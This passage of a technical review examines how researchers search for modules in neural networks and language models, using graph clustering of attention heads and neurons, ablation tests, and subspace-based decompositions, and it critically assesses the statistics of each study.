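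A large product does not prove that the connection matters. Many parts share a limited number of dimensions, so some overlap by accident. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* measured this in a one-layer transformer by computing the implied weights between its tokens, positions, learned features and outputs. The model's 2.9 million parameters became about 331 million implied weights. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to an output favoured "utions", which never followed "IN" in the training text. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, and removing the 70% with the least effect on the output barely worsened the model's predictions. This is a problem for clustering because both the n-cut and Q treat a heavy edge as a strong interaction.

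### An early search in OPT

In 2022, a project in a research training programme looked for modules in two of Meta's OPT language models, with 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Its write-up, *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models*, rejects Q because attention mixes information between tokens, so the right graph size depends on the number of tokens included.

The project first looked for a bottleneck, on the theory that a module should pass on a summary of its work. It computed how each output number changes with each input number and checked whether a few combinations of inputs accounted for all the changes. The test can't work on the whole model, because the residual stream carries the input through to the output. On single layers, the test showed a bottleneck in the MLPs but no clear one in the attention layers.

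The project then gave the models ten texts: four news articles, three machine-learning papers and three pieces of code. It compared the models' internal states at ten positions in each text. States were often more alike for texts of the same kind, especially the papers, but those for the news articles had little in common. The write-up reports no strong evidence for or against modularity.

Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, because the method groups texts rather than parts of the network. In the comments on the post, one reader suggested recording which heads and MLPs became active for each topic instead. The author replied that individual heads had not distinguished the topics much better in the smaller model. The reader also doubted that graph scores suit even perceptrons, because two neurons with opposite features can cancel out when a third neuron adds them, while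 a graph counts both connections as strengthening the link.

### Two graphs of the same heads

*Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) borrows a method from brain imaging, which distinguishes the brain's physical wiring from correlations in its activity. The paper builds a graph for each, with attention heads as the nodes.

The structural graph uses only the model's weights. An earlier head can affect a later one by changing its queries (what it looks for), its keys (what it finds at each token) or its values (what it copies). For each of these, Li and colleagues multiplied the relevant matrices and took the square root of the sum of the product's squared entries, then added the three results to get the edge weight. Because they did not divide by the size of the matrices, a head with large weights has heavy edges to many others, whatever directions it writes to.

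To build the functional graph, the researchers measured each head's activity as the length of the vector it adds to the stream for every token in a sample of text, then correlated these lengths between heads. All the heads in a layer read the same stream, so their activity rises and falls together even if they do unrelated work. The researchers therefore removed the part of each head's activity that the overall size of the stream could predict. They set negative correlations to zero and ran Louvain only on this graph.

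They tried 16 values of the resolution parameter γ, from 0.5 to 2, and write that they kept the division with the highest score, with each division scored at the γ that produced it. Taken literally, this rule would always select the lowest γ, because raising γ can only lower the score. At a γ of 0.5, even an undivided graph scores 0.5, well above the Q of 0.176 that they report for GPT-2 Small, so they presumably compared the divisions by ordinary Q.

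That Q of 0.176 is far higher than the 0.008 for the same architecture with random weights, but it is below Newman and Girvan's range for strong communities. Random weights are also a weak comparison. The paper describes a stronger one, which rewires the functional graph while preserving each head's degree, but reports no result for it. The communities may therefore be only a by-product of the heads' degrees.

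### Built-in groups and a known circuit

Li and colleagues tested whether the communities matched known structure, rather than relying on Q. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, and each layer's heads are in groups of four that share keys and values to save memory. For each group, the researchers calculated purity, the share of heads in the group's most common community. Average purity was 0.795, compared with 0.685 when they shuffled heads within layers.

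On average, 3.2 of the four heads in a group fall in the same community, compared with 2.7 by chance. The difference is modest, although it is about 16 standard deviations. The chance level is high because most heads in a layer often belong to the same community. The groups are clearer in the strength of the correlations, which averages 0.360 within groups and 0.176 between groups in the same layer.

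The test on GPT-2 Small used structure that the model had learned. Given a sentence like "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave the keys to", the model should continue with "Anna". Researchers had already traced this ability to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and sorted them into seven roles. Li and colleagues compared these roles with the communities of heads they had found using ordinary text. Their main measure was normalised mutual information, which is 0 when community and role are independent and 1 when each determines the other.

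| Measure and activity used | Trained model | Random weights | Roles shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, raw activity | 0.41 | 0.05 | about 0.17 |
| Mutual information, stream size removed | 0.37 | 0.05 | about 0.17 |
| Purity, raw activity | 0.85 | 0.70 | about 0.66 |
| Purity, stream size removed | 0.81 | 0.70 | about 0.66 |

The shuffled roles are the better baseline because, with only 26 heads and seven roles, some agreement arises by chance. The real gain in mutual information is therefore 0.20 to 0.24, rather than the 0.32 to 0.36 measured against random weights. By purity, about four or five more heads are in the expected community than would be by chance. All four results are statistically significant.

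However, the shuffle does not control for depth. Heads with the same role tend to be in the same or neighbouring layers, and the functional graph has strong correlations within layers, so communities that just followed the layers would recover some of the roles. A comparison with groups made from neighbouring layers would show how much of the match is due to depth, but the paper does not include one.

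The structural edges were also a poor predictor of which heads were active together. Across all pairs of heads in different layers, the correlation between structural and functional edges was −0.03 in GPT-2 Small, 0.00 in Pythia-160M and 0.075 in Llama. It was higher in some parts of the models, reaching 0.20 in the middle and late layers of GPT-2 Small and 0.40 in the early layers of Pythia. The low overall correlations may partly reflect how the graphs were built, since the structural graph depends on the size of the weights and the functional graph ignores the direction of the heads' outputs.

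### A map from weights alone

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, divided the product of two matrices by their sizes. If W is the matrix with which one part writes and R the matrix with which another reads, their coupling is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. C is between 0 and 1 and depends on whether the two parts use the same directions, not on how large their weights are. It also avoids the rescaling problem of rectifier networks, at least inside a head. Doubling a head's value matrix and halving its output matrix leaves W unchanged.

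If the directions were random, C² would average 1/d for a stream of d numbers. In each of the seven trained models that Wang mapped, between 70% and 89% of the couplings between heads differed from chance by more than two standard deviations. Some were stronger than chance and others were weaker, as if training had reduced the overlap between some heads. In Pythia, strong couplings appeared within the first 1,000 training steps, while the weaker-than-chance couplings developed later.

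Because nearly half of the couplings in GPT-2 Small were significantly above chance, that test was useless for picking out links. Wang built the graph in these steps instead:

1. Compute C separately for queries, keys and values, which gives 28,512 couplings between heads.
2. Compare each coupling with others of the same kind that span the same number of layers.
3. Keep the couplings that are exceptionally strong for their kind, with a threshold meant to limit false discoveries to 5%. This left 1,051.
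4. Link two heads if at least one coupling between them remains, and weight the link by how many remain.
5. Run Louvain on the largest connected part of the graph, which has 133 heads and 717 links.

Louvain found five communities, of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads, with a Q of 0.283. Each community spans at least eight of the model's twelve layers, so these are not the groups of adjacent layers that can give deep networks a low n-cut.

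Wang reports a Q of 0.283 but gives no null model for it. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral derived an approximate Q of (1 − 2/√S)(2/k)^(2/3) for a random graph with S nodes and an average of k links per node. With Wang's 133 nodes and 10.8 links per node, this gives about 0.27, so a Q of 0.283 is not by itself evidence that the heads form communities. The formula ignores link weights and the fact that links only join heads in different layers, so a proper test would need to randomly rewire Wang's own graph. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) also computed modularity for graphs of attention heads, in Qwen models, and treated higher values as a sign of more separated functional communities, which the score alone cannot establish.

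If each community's share of the link weight matches its share of the heads, a Q of 0.283 also means that about half of the weight runs between communities. Wang's graph includes only the strongest 4% of couplings, and it leaves out the avoidance between heads, which might be the better place to look for separation.

The stability of the communities is more encouraging. Wang ran Louvain with ten random seeds and compared the first run's division with the other nine using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for groupings that agree only by chance. The average was 0.84 and the minimum was 0.67. Random graphs tend to have many different divisions with similar scores, so the runs would probably agree less if the communities were only noise.

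The communities also matched a known function. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Wang identified the five strongest induction heads in GPT-2 Small by their behaviour, and all five were in the 30-head community with every seed. If the five were spread at random over the 133 heads, the chance of all of them being in the same community would be about 1 in 440. Louvain's grouping makes sense because the five heads are in neighbouring layers and their keys have the same strongest source, a head in layer 4 that attends to the previous token.

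### Switching off the induction community

Wang tested the community by ablation. The model read a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. An intact model predicts the copy much better than the first block, and this advantage measures its ability to copy. Wang replaced the heads' outputs with their averages, rather than zeros, to avoid disturbing the rest of the model more than necessary.

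The table shows how much of the advantage disappeared. The first control takes the same number of random heads from each layer. The second takes an equal number from anywhere outside the community.

| Model | Heads in the community | Copying lost | First control | Second control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 30 of 144 | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 47 of 384 | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
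| GPT-2 Large | 184 of 720 | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 25 of 144 | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |

The results for the two smaller GPT-2 models are convincing. The GPT-Neo result is uninformative because ablating random groups did almost as much damage, and Wang treats it as a caveat. In GPT-2 Large, the ablation also badly damaged the model's predictions of ordinary text.

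For Pythia-2.8B, the first control is poor because the community fills more than half of many layers, so half of the "random" heads came from the community itself. The second control switched off 443 of the 581 heads outside the community, and copying got only slightly worse, so it depends very little on those heads. However, the community contains 43% of the model's heads, which makes it too large to count as a specialised part.

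The heads in the GPT-2 Small community are partly redundant. Switching off the five induction heads removed 60.8% of the copying advantage, and switching off the other 25 removed 72.9%. Of those 25, switching off only the layer 4 head that attends to the previous token removed 1.9%, and switching off the remaining 24 removed 13.5%. One random group matched to those 24 removed 36.1%, so the 24 would not have stood out from random groups if Wang had tested them alone.

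The community also contains heads that probably do work other than copying. Switching off the whole community raised the model's prediction error on ordinary text by 0.51 nats, compared with 0.09 for the five induction heads alone. Some of the increase may come from lost copying, which helps with ordinary text too. Wang did not test whether the community could copy without the other heads, or what the other four communities do.

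### Weight matrices linked by skills

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) used larger nodes in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*. They treated each attention and MLP weight matrix as one node, giving seven nodes per layer. They studied Llama 2, its chat version and Vicuna, each with about seven billion parameters.

Their edges don't measure whether two matrices exchange signals. They link matrices that matter for the same skills, as follows:

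1. GPT-3.5 read up to 100 questions from each of 174 multiple-choice datasets and picked the skills that each question required, from a list of 53 such as planning and working memory.
2. For each dataset, the researchers pruned the model to remove the weights that mattered least for that dataset. A matrix counted as important if many of its weights survived and the pruning changed the model's accuracy little.
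3. They combined the two results to score each matrix for each skill, then linked matrices with high scores for the same skills.

They also built the reverse graph, which links skills that rely on the same matrices. They ran Louvain on it and compared the communities with four categories from cognitive science: memory, executive function, language and social cognition. The adjusted Rand index stayed between about −0.05 and 0.08 for all three models and every amount of pruning, so the communities matched the categories about as well as expected by chance.

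This is weak evidence about the models because the skill labels are doubtful. The list includes abilities such as echoic memory, which is memory for sounds, even though the questions are in writing. If GPT-3.5 assigned skills inconsistently, even a model with clearly separated skills could fail the test.

The graph of matrices had communities with different mixes of skills. The paper's measurements seem to contradict its description of them as "tightly knit within communities but loosely connected across different communities". It uses a participation coefficient, which is 0 if all of a matrix's links go to one community and approaches 1 as they spread over many. Most matrices had values between 0.6 and 1. At 0.6, no community can receive more than about 63% of a matrix's links, and the limit is lower at higher values.

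Bhandari and colleagues then tested the communities by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. They matched datasets to communities by their skills and updated only the matrices in the matching community. For comparison, they also tried updating an equal number of randomly chosen matrices, and updating all of them. Updating the matching community changed the weights most, but the resulting model was no more accurate than with the random selection. Updating all the matrices gave the highest accuracy.

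However, the random selection was limited, because it replaced each matrix with one of the same type from only one or two layers away. If neighbouring layers do similar work, the two groups could perform equally well even if skills are localised. Fine-tuning also tests where a model can learn something new, which may not be where it already stores a skill. Ablating the communities and testing each skill would have been more direct.

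### Heads with one role and heads in one chain

Both Wang and Li et al. recovered known heads in GPT-2 Small without labels, but they found different kinds of groups. In the circuit that completes the sentence about Anna and Ben, some heads detect that "Ben" has occurred twice, later heads use this to steer attention away from "Ben", and the last heads copy "Anna". If each community contained exactly one role, every step would cross from one community to another, so a perfect match with the roles would be evidence against separable modules, at least for this task.

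Like the clusters that Lange and colleagues found in perceptrons, the shared-key groups in Llama consist of similar parts. The four heads in a group are in the same layer, so they cannot send information to one another. They are active together because they read the residual stream in partly the same way.

Wang's induction community is closer to what Simon meant by a subsystem, because it contains both the previous-token head and the induction heads that depend on it. The ablations give some evidence that this chain can work with much of the rest of the model switched off, but Wang froze only attention heads and left every MLP running. In GPT-2 Small, switching off the 1,000 neurons most strongly coupled to the induction heads reduced copying by 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random neurons. Even this community therefore relies on MLP neurons, which the graph of heads leaves out.

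## Neuron communities in a language model

The graphs of attention heads leave out the MLPs, which in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B contain 14,336 neurons in each of 32 layers, or about 459,000 in all. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched these neurons for small groups that the model uses repeatedly, in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. The team works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks.

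*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) had already traced tasks that the researchers chose in advance, such as subject–verb agreement, to small sets of neurons. Shilov and colleagues started with ordinary text instead and examined what each group of neurons did only afterwards.

### From ten million prompts to a graph

Each prompt is a piece of text that breaks off, so that the model has to predict the next token. At the last token of the prompt, every neuron gets the score

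a = |h × ∂log p/∂h|

where h is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of the model's top prediction. The derivative gives the rate at which log p changes with the activation, so the product estimates how much log p would change if the neuron were off. For example, an activation of 2 and a rate of 0.3 give a score of 0.6, which means that switching off the neuron should change the probability by a factor of about 1.8. One pass forward and one pass backward through the model give the scores of all the neurons, while real ablations would take a separate run for each.

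The estimate assumes that the effect is linear, which it often isn't. As a check, the researchers used neurons in layer 18 that earlier work had linked to arithmetic. The 40 neurons with the highest average scores included 17 of the 28 known neurons for addition and 14 of the 15 for questions about weekdays.

Shilov and colleagues then built the graph and clustered it in these steps:

1. On each of ten million prompts, keep the five neurons with the highest scores in each of the first 30 layers. The last two layers seemed to spread their work over too many neurons.
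2. For every pair of neurons, count the prompts on which both made the list.
3. Turn the count into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the count expected from how often each neuron appears. Draw an edge with this weight if the count is at least 5 and the z-score at least 8.
4. Run the Leiden algorithm at six resolutions and pool the communities.
5. Remove 17 "always on" neurons, which make the list on more than a fifth of all prompts, and keep the communities with at most 128 neurons.

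The third step is needed because neurons that appear on many prompts often appear together by chance. If two neurons each appear on a million of the ten million prompts, they should appear together about 100,000 times by chance, so a count of 100,300 is only about one standard deviation too high. For two neurons that each appear on 1,000 prompts, the expected count is 0.1, so a count of 50 gives a z-score of about 158. Raw counts would make the first link about 2,000 times as heavy as the second.

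Q makes a similar correction, but the researchers used Leiden with a different score, the Constant Potts Model. This score adds up the edge weight inside each community and subtracts a fixed amount, γ, for every pair of members. *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection* (2011) describes γ as a threshold that link density should exceed within communities and stay below between them. The threshold doesn't change with the size of the rest of the graph, so small groups don't merge just because the graph is large. The score doesn't correct for popularity, so popularity has to be removed from the edges beforehand.

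The six values of γ ran from 32 to 1,024. If the z-scores have their usual form, an average z-score of 32 between the members of a community corresponds to a correlation of about 0.01 between their appearances, and 1,024 to about 0.32. A high γ finds neurons that nearly always matter together, but it breaks up a mechanism whose neurons each handle only some of the cases. A low γ keeps such a mechanism whole but may attach unrelated neurons to a tight group. *Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach* had concluded more generally that no single γ is right when communities differ widely in size. In Llama, the best single value explained 5.7% of new prompts, in the sense defined below, and all six together explained 10.3%. Adding eight more values raised this by less than 0.1 percentage points.

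### Three tests for each community

Neurons that appear together may not function together, so the researchers tested the communities by ablation on about nine million new prompts. They set activations to zero at the last token and measured the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions, which is 0 when the predictions are identical. If the model was certain of a token, a divergence of 0.7 means the token's probability fell to about 50%, and 0.2 means it fell to about 82%.

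Each test applies to a set of layers, S, in which the community has neurons.

| Test | MLP neurons switched off in S | Divergence needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |

On many prompts, the MLPs in a few layers hardly affect the prediction, so any group of neurons in those layers would seem sufficient. The test of layer necessity rules out these cases.

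A community "explains" a prompt if it passes all three tests with the same S. This is a loose use of "explains", because the tests leave intact the attention heads, the MLPs in all other layers and the whole computation at earlier tokens. The researchers also tried many choices of S for each community and required only one to succeed.

### Six neurons for the word after "an"

One community makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". It passed the three tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended with "an" used as an article. The community might still matter on only a few of the prompts that end this way, so Shilov and colleagues tested its six neurons, which are in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14, on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", drawn regardless of whether the community had passed on them.

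| MLP neurons left in the six layers | Median divergence | Average change in the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| All except the six | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| The six and four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

These layers have 86,016 MLP neurons, and ten of them are enough to preserve the prediction on a typical prompt. Switching off six random neurons changed most predictions very little, so the damage in the first row is not a general effect of setting activations to zero. For the prompt "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction changed from "essential" to "crucial".

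Removing the six neurons does more damage than removing nearly everything in their layers. Some of the other neurons probably promote words that would follow "a", and the six normally outweigh them. On some prompts these effects don't matter, because a stock phrase such as "to give you an example" already determines the next word.

To see how the six neurons work together, the researchers tested all 64 subsets of them on 100 prompts on which the full community had passed. In every test, they kept the four always-on neurons on and turned off all other MLP neurons in the six layers.

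| Community neurons kept | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Layers 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 is by far the strongest, yet the other five can replace it almost perfectly. The researchers call this redundant voting, a description that fits these neurons better than it fit the three modules in Liu and colleagues' addition network. Ablating the neurons one at a time would not have revealed the mechanism, since each of the six looks dispensable.

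Other communities are less redundant. In a group of seven neurons that helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text, removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

An edge in the graph means that two neurons matter on the same prompts, whether or not one sends a signal to the other. The "an" neurons could therefore be redundant, with each one separately detecting the article and pushing the residual stream in the same direction. A chain in which each neuron uses the previous one's result would give the same edges. The researchers expect to find both kinds of community and leave distinguishing them to later work.

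### How many predictions the communities explain

Communities of at most 128 neurons explained 10.3% of the new prompts in at least one layer. A single community explained at least four layers on 8.7% of prompts and at least twelve on 3.3%. Communities of at most 16 neurons still explained 6.7% of prompts in at least one layer.

Some communities would pass the tests by luck, or because they contain one powerful neuron. To estimate how many, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities within each layer. This preserved each community's size and layers, and the number of communities each neuron belonged to. The shuffled communities explained about 3% of prompts.

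That figure comes from a smaller run, in which the researchers built the communities from one million prompts and tested them on 852,263 others. The real communities explained 9.94% in that run and the shuffled ones 2.91%, so these are the two numbers to compare. The control is demanding because it shuffled only communities that had explained at least one prompt, and so reused neurons already known to matter. Even so, it suggests that nearly a third of the coverage, counting explanations of one layer or more, doesn't depend on which neurons are grouped together. Longer explanations should be harder to match by luck, since a single strong neuron can't account for several layers, but confirming this would require a shuffled figure for four or twelve layers.

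The smaller run also compared different ways of scoring neurons. Activation alone gave coverage of 2.72%, gradient alone 6.31%, and their product 9.94%. Lange and colleagues had found that, in small perceptrons, clustering neurons by what drives them gives different groups than clustering them by what they affect. In Llama, the effect on the output (gradient) works better than activation for finding groups that pass these tests, and combining the two works better still.

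### What the communities do

An OpenAI language model classified the 5,281 communities that were found with γ = 256 and explained at least ten prompts. The third column gives each class's share of the prompts these communities explained.

| Class | Communities | Prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 42.3% | 31.3% | Predicting "each" where "each other" is coming |
| Token suppression | 19.5% | 19.6% | Holding down the word "fraction" |
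| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% | Closing a parenthesis |
| Topic | 9.0% | 3.0% | Favouring football vocabulary |
| Sub-word completion | 8.0% | 6.0% | Finishing a word split into several tokens |
| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% | Adding, or copying a name |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% | Choosing "is" or "are" after "there" |
| Other | 5.3% | 2.5% | – |

The researchers treat these labels as illustrations because automatic descriptions of neurons are often wrong or too broad, but the proportions are still informative. Most communities correspond to a particular word or phrase, while a few grammatical ones cover many prompts. Retrieval and computation, which come closest to what people usually mean by a skill, account for less than 0.2% of all prompts tested at this resolution.

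One of the rarer communities, a group of eight neurons in layers 18 and 19, supports addition. Switching these neurons off changed the model's prediction for the prompt "are 43 active cases (40 at the border and" from "three" to "four". Another group, of 42 neurons in layers 18 to 21, takes part in multiplication, division, prime factorisation and the conversion of kilometres to miles. Its reuse across such different texts is good evidence that it has a general function.

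The case that token suppression serves a function is weaker. In one example, "fractions" was already the model's top prediction, with a probability of 0.21, and switching off the two neurons that suppress this word raised its probability to 0.74. The neurons may only be correcting a bias that other parts of the model introduce.

### Small groups in an undivided model

Each community is a small group of neurons that Llama reuses, and together the communities do not divide the model into parts. About one prompt in ten has an explanation in terms of these communities, and that explanation covers only some layers' contribution to one prediction. The "an" neurons depend on attention and on the other 26 layers, so the tests don't establish that they form a nearly independent subsystem in Simon's sense.

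The tests could also miss other things a community does. Because 99.7% of its successes involve "an", the community is rarely both necessary and sufficient for other predictions, but it could still contribute to them without passing all three tests. Switching it off on ordinary text and measuring how much the model's predictions worsen would show how specialised it is.

Several choices limit what the method can find. It examines only the last token, so in "2+5=" it can miss neurons that process the 2 and the 5 before the equals sign. Leiden puts each neuron in one community at a given resolution, which can separate neurons that work together if one of them also belongs to another mechanism. Pooling the resolutions only partly relaxes this constraint. The always-on neurons stay active in the sufficiency test, so the test can't show whether a community is sufficient without them.

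The results also depend on the text and on γ. The researchers added a few hundred thousand prompts for behaviours they thought few neurons would control, such as grammar in other languages and computer code. This can't have raised coverage much, because the smaller run was tested only on general web, encyclopedia and mathematics text and reached nearly the same figure. If a mechanism is rare in the text, its neurons may still appear together too rarely to form a community, so 10.3% is not an upper limit.

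It is also unclear whether larger models have equally small groups. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counted the neurons that a model must keep on each token to preserve its predictions. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

### A method that assigns every neuron

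Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models*, did divide whole models. They recorded how strongly each MLP neuron in three Qwen2.5 models responded to each of many texts, then sorted the neurons and the texts together into between 5 and 20 modules. Every neuron and every text had to go into exactly one module. The algorithm moves neurons and texts in turn to raise the product of two quantities, the average activation of a module's neurons on its own texts and a balance score that penalises small modules:

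balance = K / (1/(n₁s₁) + … + 1/(nₖsₖ))

Here K is the number of modules, and nᵢ and sᵢ are the numbers of neurons and texts in module i. With 200 neurons and 200 texts, two equal modules score 10,000. If one module has 190 neurons and 190 texts and the other has 10 of each, the score is about 200, so the average activation would have to be 50 times as high for the algorithm to choose this split. A group as small as the "an" neurons could never become a module under this rule.

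The modules matched recognisable topics such as programming, mathematics and writing. When Yu and colleagues asked for more modules, the programming one split into more specialised ones. They also trained a simple classifier to predict a text's category from the average activation of each module. For the largest model with 15 modules, it classified 82.4% of new texts correctly, compared with 79.1% for modules found by k-means. The advantage is modest, and even k-means modules carry most of the information about the topic. This evidence does not fully support the word "decoupled" in the title. The method looks for groups of neurons and texts with high activation in common, so it is expected to find them. The evaluation used activations and classifiers rather than ablation, so a module could respond mostly to mathematics but contribute little to solving it.

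### Tasks grouped as in the human brain

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), Han, Andreas and colleagues began with groups of tasks instead of groups of neurons. They took 46 tasks from four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. To score a neuron, they multiplied the difference in its activation between the two questions by its estimated effect on the choice of answer. They then compared the highest-scoring 0.1% of MLP neurons for every pair of tasks, in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

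The overlap between two tasks, meaning the share of neurons on either list that were on both, averaged 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% across domains. Clustering the tasks by overlap largely recovered the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78. Clustering them by the similarity of the questions' wording gave an index of at most 0.39, so shared vocabulary does not fully explain the result. In GPT-2, which fails at the reasoning tasks, the language tasks separated from the rest, but the different kinds of reasoning did not clearly separate from each other.

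Ablation also supported the division. Han and colleagues replaced the activations of one task's top neurons with those from the other question in each pair. Accuracy on other tasks in the same domain fell by 25.9 percentage points on average, against 2.5 for tasks in other domains. The contrast was strongest for language and was not statistically significant for social reasoning. The drops are large because the substituted activations push the model towards the wrong answer. When the researchers substituted average activations instead in one of the models, the drop within formal reasoning shrank from 32.9 to 8.0 points and the drop within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8, though both remained larger than the drops across domains.

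This is good evidence of functional specialisation among the most important neurons, but the title's "modular architecture" suggests more separation than the overlaps do. An overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks in the same domain share only about 23% of their top neurons. Tasks in different domains share about 6%, far more than the 0.1% expected for random selections from the whole model. The domains are also less distinct when the lists are longer. With the top 5% of neurons, the overlaps were 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. In the one model tested this way, ablation lowered scores by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 across them.

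## Clustering learned features and subspaces instead of neurons

The nodes in nearly all the graphs so far are parts that a network's design defines, such as neurons, attention heads and weight matrices. But a network can perform a function using a direction, which is a weighted combination of many neurons, or a subspace, which contains every combination of a few directions. Two subspaces can be completely separate even if both use every neuron, and clustering the neurons would then miss real modules.

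### How a rotation can hide modules

A simple example is a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. Input a feeds hidden neuron c, which feeds output e, while b feeds d, which feeds f. All four weights are 1 and each neuron outputs the sum of its inputs, so the network copies a to e and b to f. The weight graph consists of two unconnected modules, {a, c, e} and {b, d, f}, with an n-cut of 0 and a Q of 0.5.

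Suppose the hidden neurons instead compute

c = (a − b)/√2 and d = (a + b)/√2

and the outputs compute

e = (c + d)/√2 and f = (d − c)/√2

The first pair of formulas rotates the hidden layer by 45 degrees and the second rotates it back, so e still equals a and f still equals b. But the weight graph now has all eight possible edges, each with a weight of about 0.71. No division has a Q above 0, and the lowest n-cut for two clusters is 1, the level expected by chance. A shuffle test would not help, because shuffling weights of equal size leaves the graph unchanged.

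Ablating neurons would be just as misleading. Switching off c turns both outputs into (a + b)/2, as if the network had no specialised parts. To find those parts, one has to switch off a direction instead. Removing the hidden activity along (c + d)/√2 erases a and leaves b intact.

Rectifiers limit this freedom because they act on each neuron separately. If a is 1 and b is 2, the rotated c is −0.71, which a rectifier would set to zero, and both outputs would be 1.5 instead of 1 and 2. Reordering the neurons and the rescaling that distorts n-cuts are the only linear changes to a rectifier layer that the next layer can undo for every input. This is some reason to treat rectifier neurons as natural units, though training can still produce a solution that mixes functions across them.

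The residual stream has no such nonlinearity. Attention heads and MLPs read the stream by multiplying it by matrices and write to it by addition, so rotating the whole stream and adjusting the matrices to match changes no outputs. (Transformers also normalise the stream, but this mostly rescales its length, which a rotation preserves.) The stream's individual coordinates are therefore arbitrary as far as the model's function is concerned.

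This doesn't undermine the main language-model graphs. Wang's coupling multiplies one head's read matrix by another's write matrix, so rotating the residual stream doesn't change the product. Shilov and colleagues clustered MLP neurons, whose activations come after a nonlinearity.

### Modules at three levels

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested whether networks contain modules that a clustering of neurons would miss. They multiplied a layer's activity by a matrix and split the result into three blocks: one for each of two chosen functions, and a residual block for everything else. They allowed three kinds of matrix, each more flexible than the one before:

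- At the unit level, the matrix only reorders the neurons, so each function must have its own neurons.
- At the orthogonal level, it can also rotate the activity, which preserves lengths and angles.
- At the linear level, it can be any invertible matrix that doesn't stretch some directions too much more than others.

The linear level matters when two functions use directions that aren't at right angles. If the directions are 45 degrees apart, removing everything along the first also shortens the second to 71% of its length. A linear map that uses the two directions as separate axes can remove one without affecting the other.

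The researchers first applied the method to recurrent networks with 256 hidden neurons. They adjusted the matrix so that a simple readout could perform each task from that task's block alone. Then they ran the network on new trials and set one block to zero at every time step. Their score comes from the double dissociation, a standard test in neuroscience in which damage to one part impairs only one function and damage to another part impairs only the other:

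score = smaller intended drop in accuracy − larger unintended drop

If this is negative, the score is 0.

Each network had learned 11 cognitive tasks. The researchers chose two unrelated ones, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. The table compares networks that use softplus, a smooth version of the rectifier, with those that use tanh, which levels off for large positive and large negative inputs.

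| How the two blocks were found | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking neurons by which task varies them more | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Learned reordering of neurons | – | 0.08 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, the rotation finds fairly clear modules for these tasks that studying only the neurons would miss. This fits with Qian and colleagues' finding that their noise penalty also produced less modular connections when neurons' outputs levelled off. In the softplus network, the linear map did slightly worse than the rotation, even though every rotation is also a linear map. The search evidently doesn't always find the best solution, so a low score is only weak evidence that two functions can't be separated.

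Ten other tanh networks took moving coloured dots as input and had to output either the motion or the colour, depending on a signal. A linear map separated the two functions in these networks, but neither reordering nor rotation did.

| Block switched off | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
| Motion | 51% | 84% |
| Colour | 85% | 56% |
| Residual | 72% | 72% |

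Since there are two possible answers, 51% is about chance. The last row shows that both functions also depend on the residual block, so the network doesn't consist of two independent parts.

Saha and colleagues also found the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion, and another for colour. The predictions accounted for about 77% of the variance, but removing either direction lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. So even when information can be read from a direction, the network may not use it in that form.

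### Style, content, grammar and meaning

For image and language models, the researchers trained the matrix on pairs of inputs that share only one property. They redrew 800 photographs in the styles of 800 paintings, then trained one block to give similar values to pictures of the same scene and the other to do so for pictures in the same style. For language, they used pairs of sentences with the same meaning in different words and pairs with the same grammar but different content.

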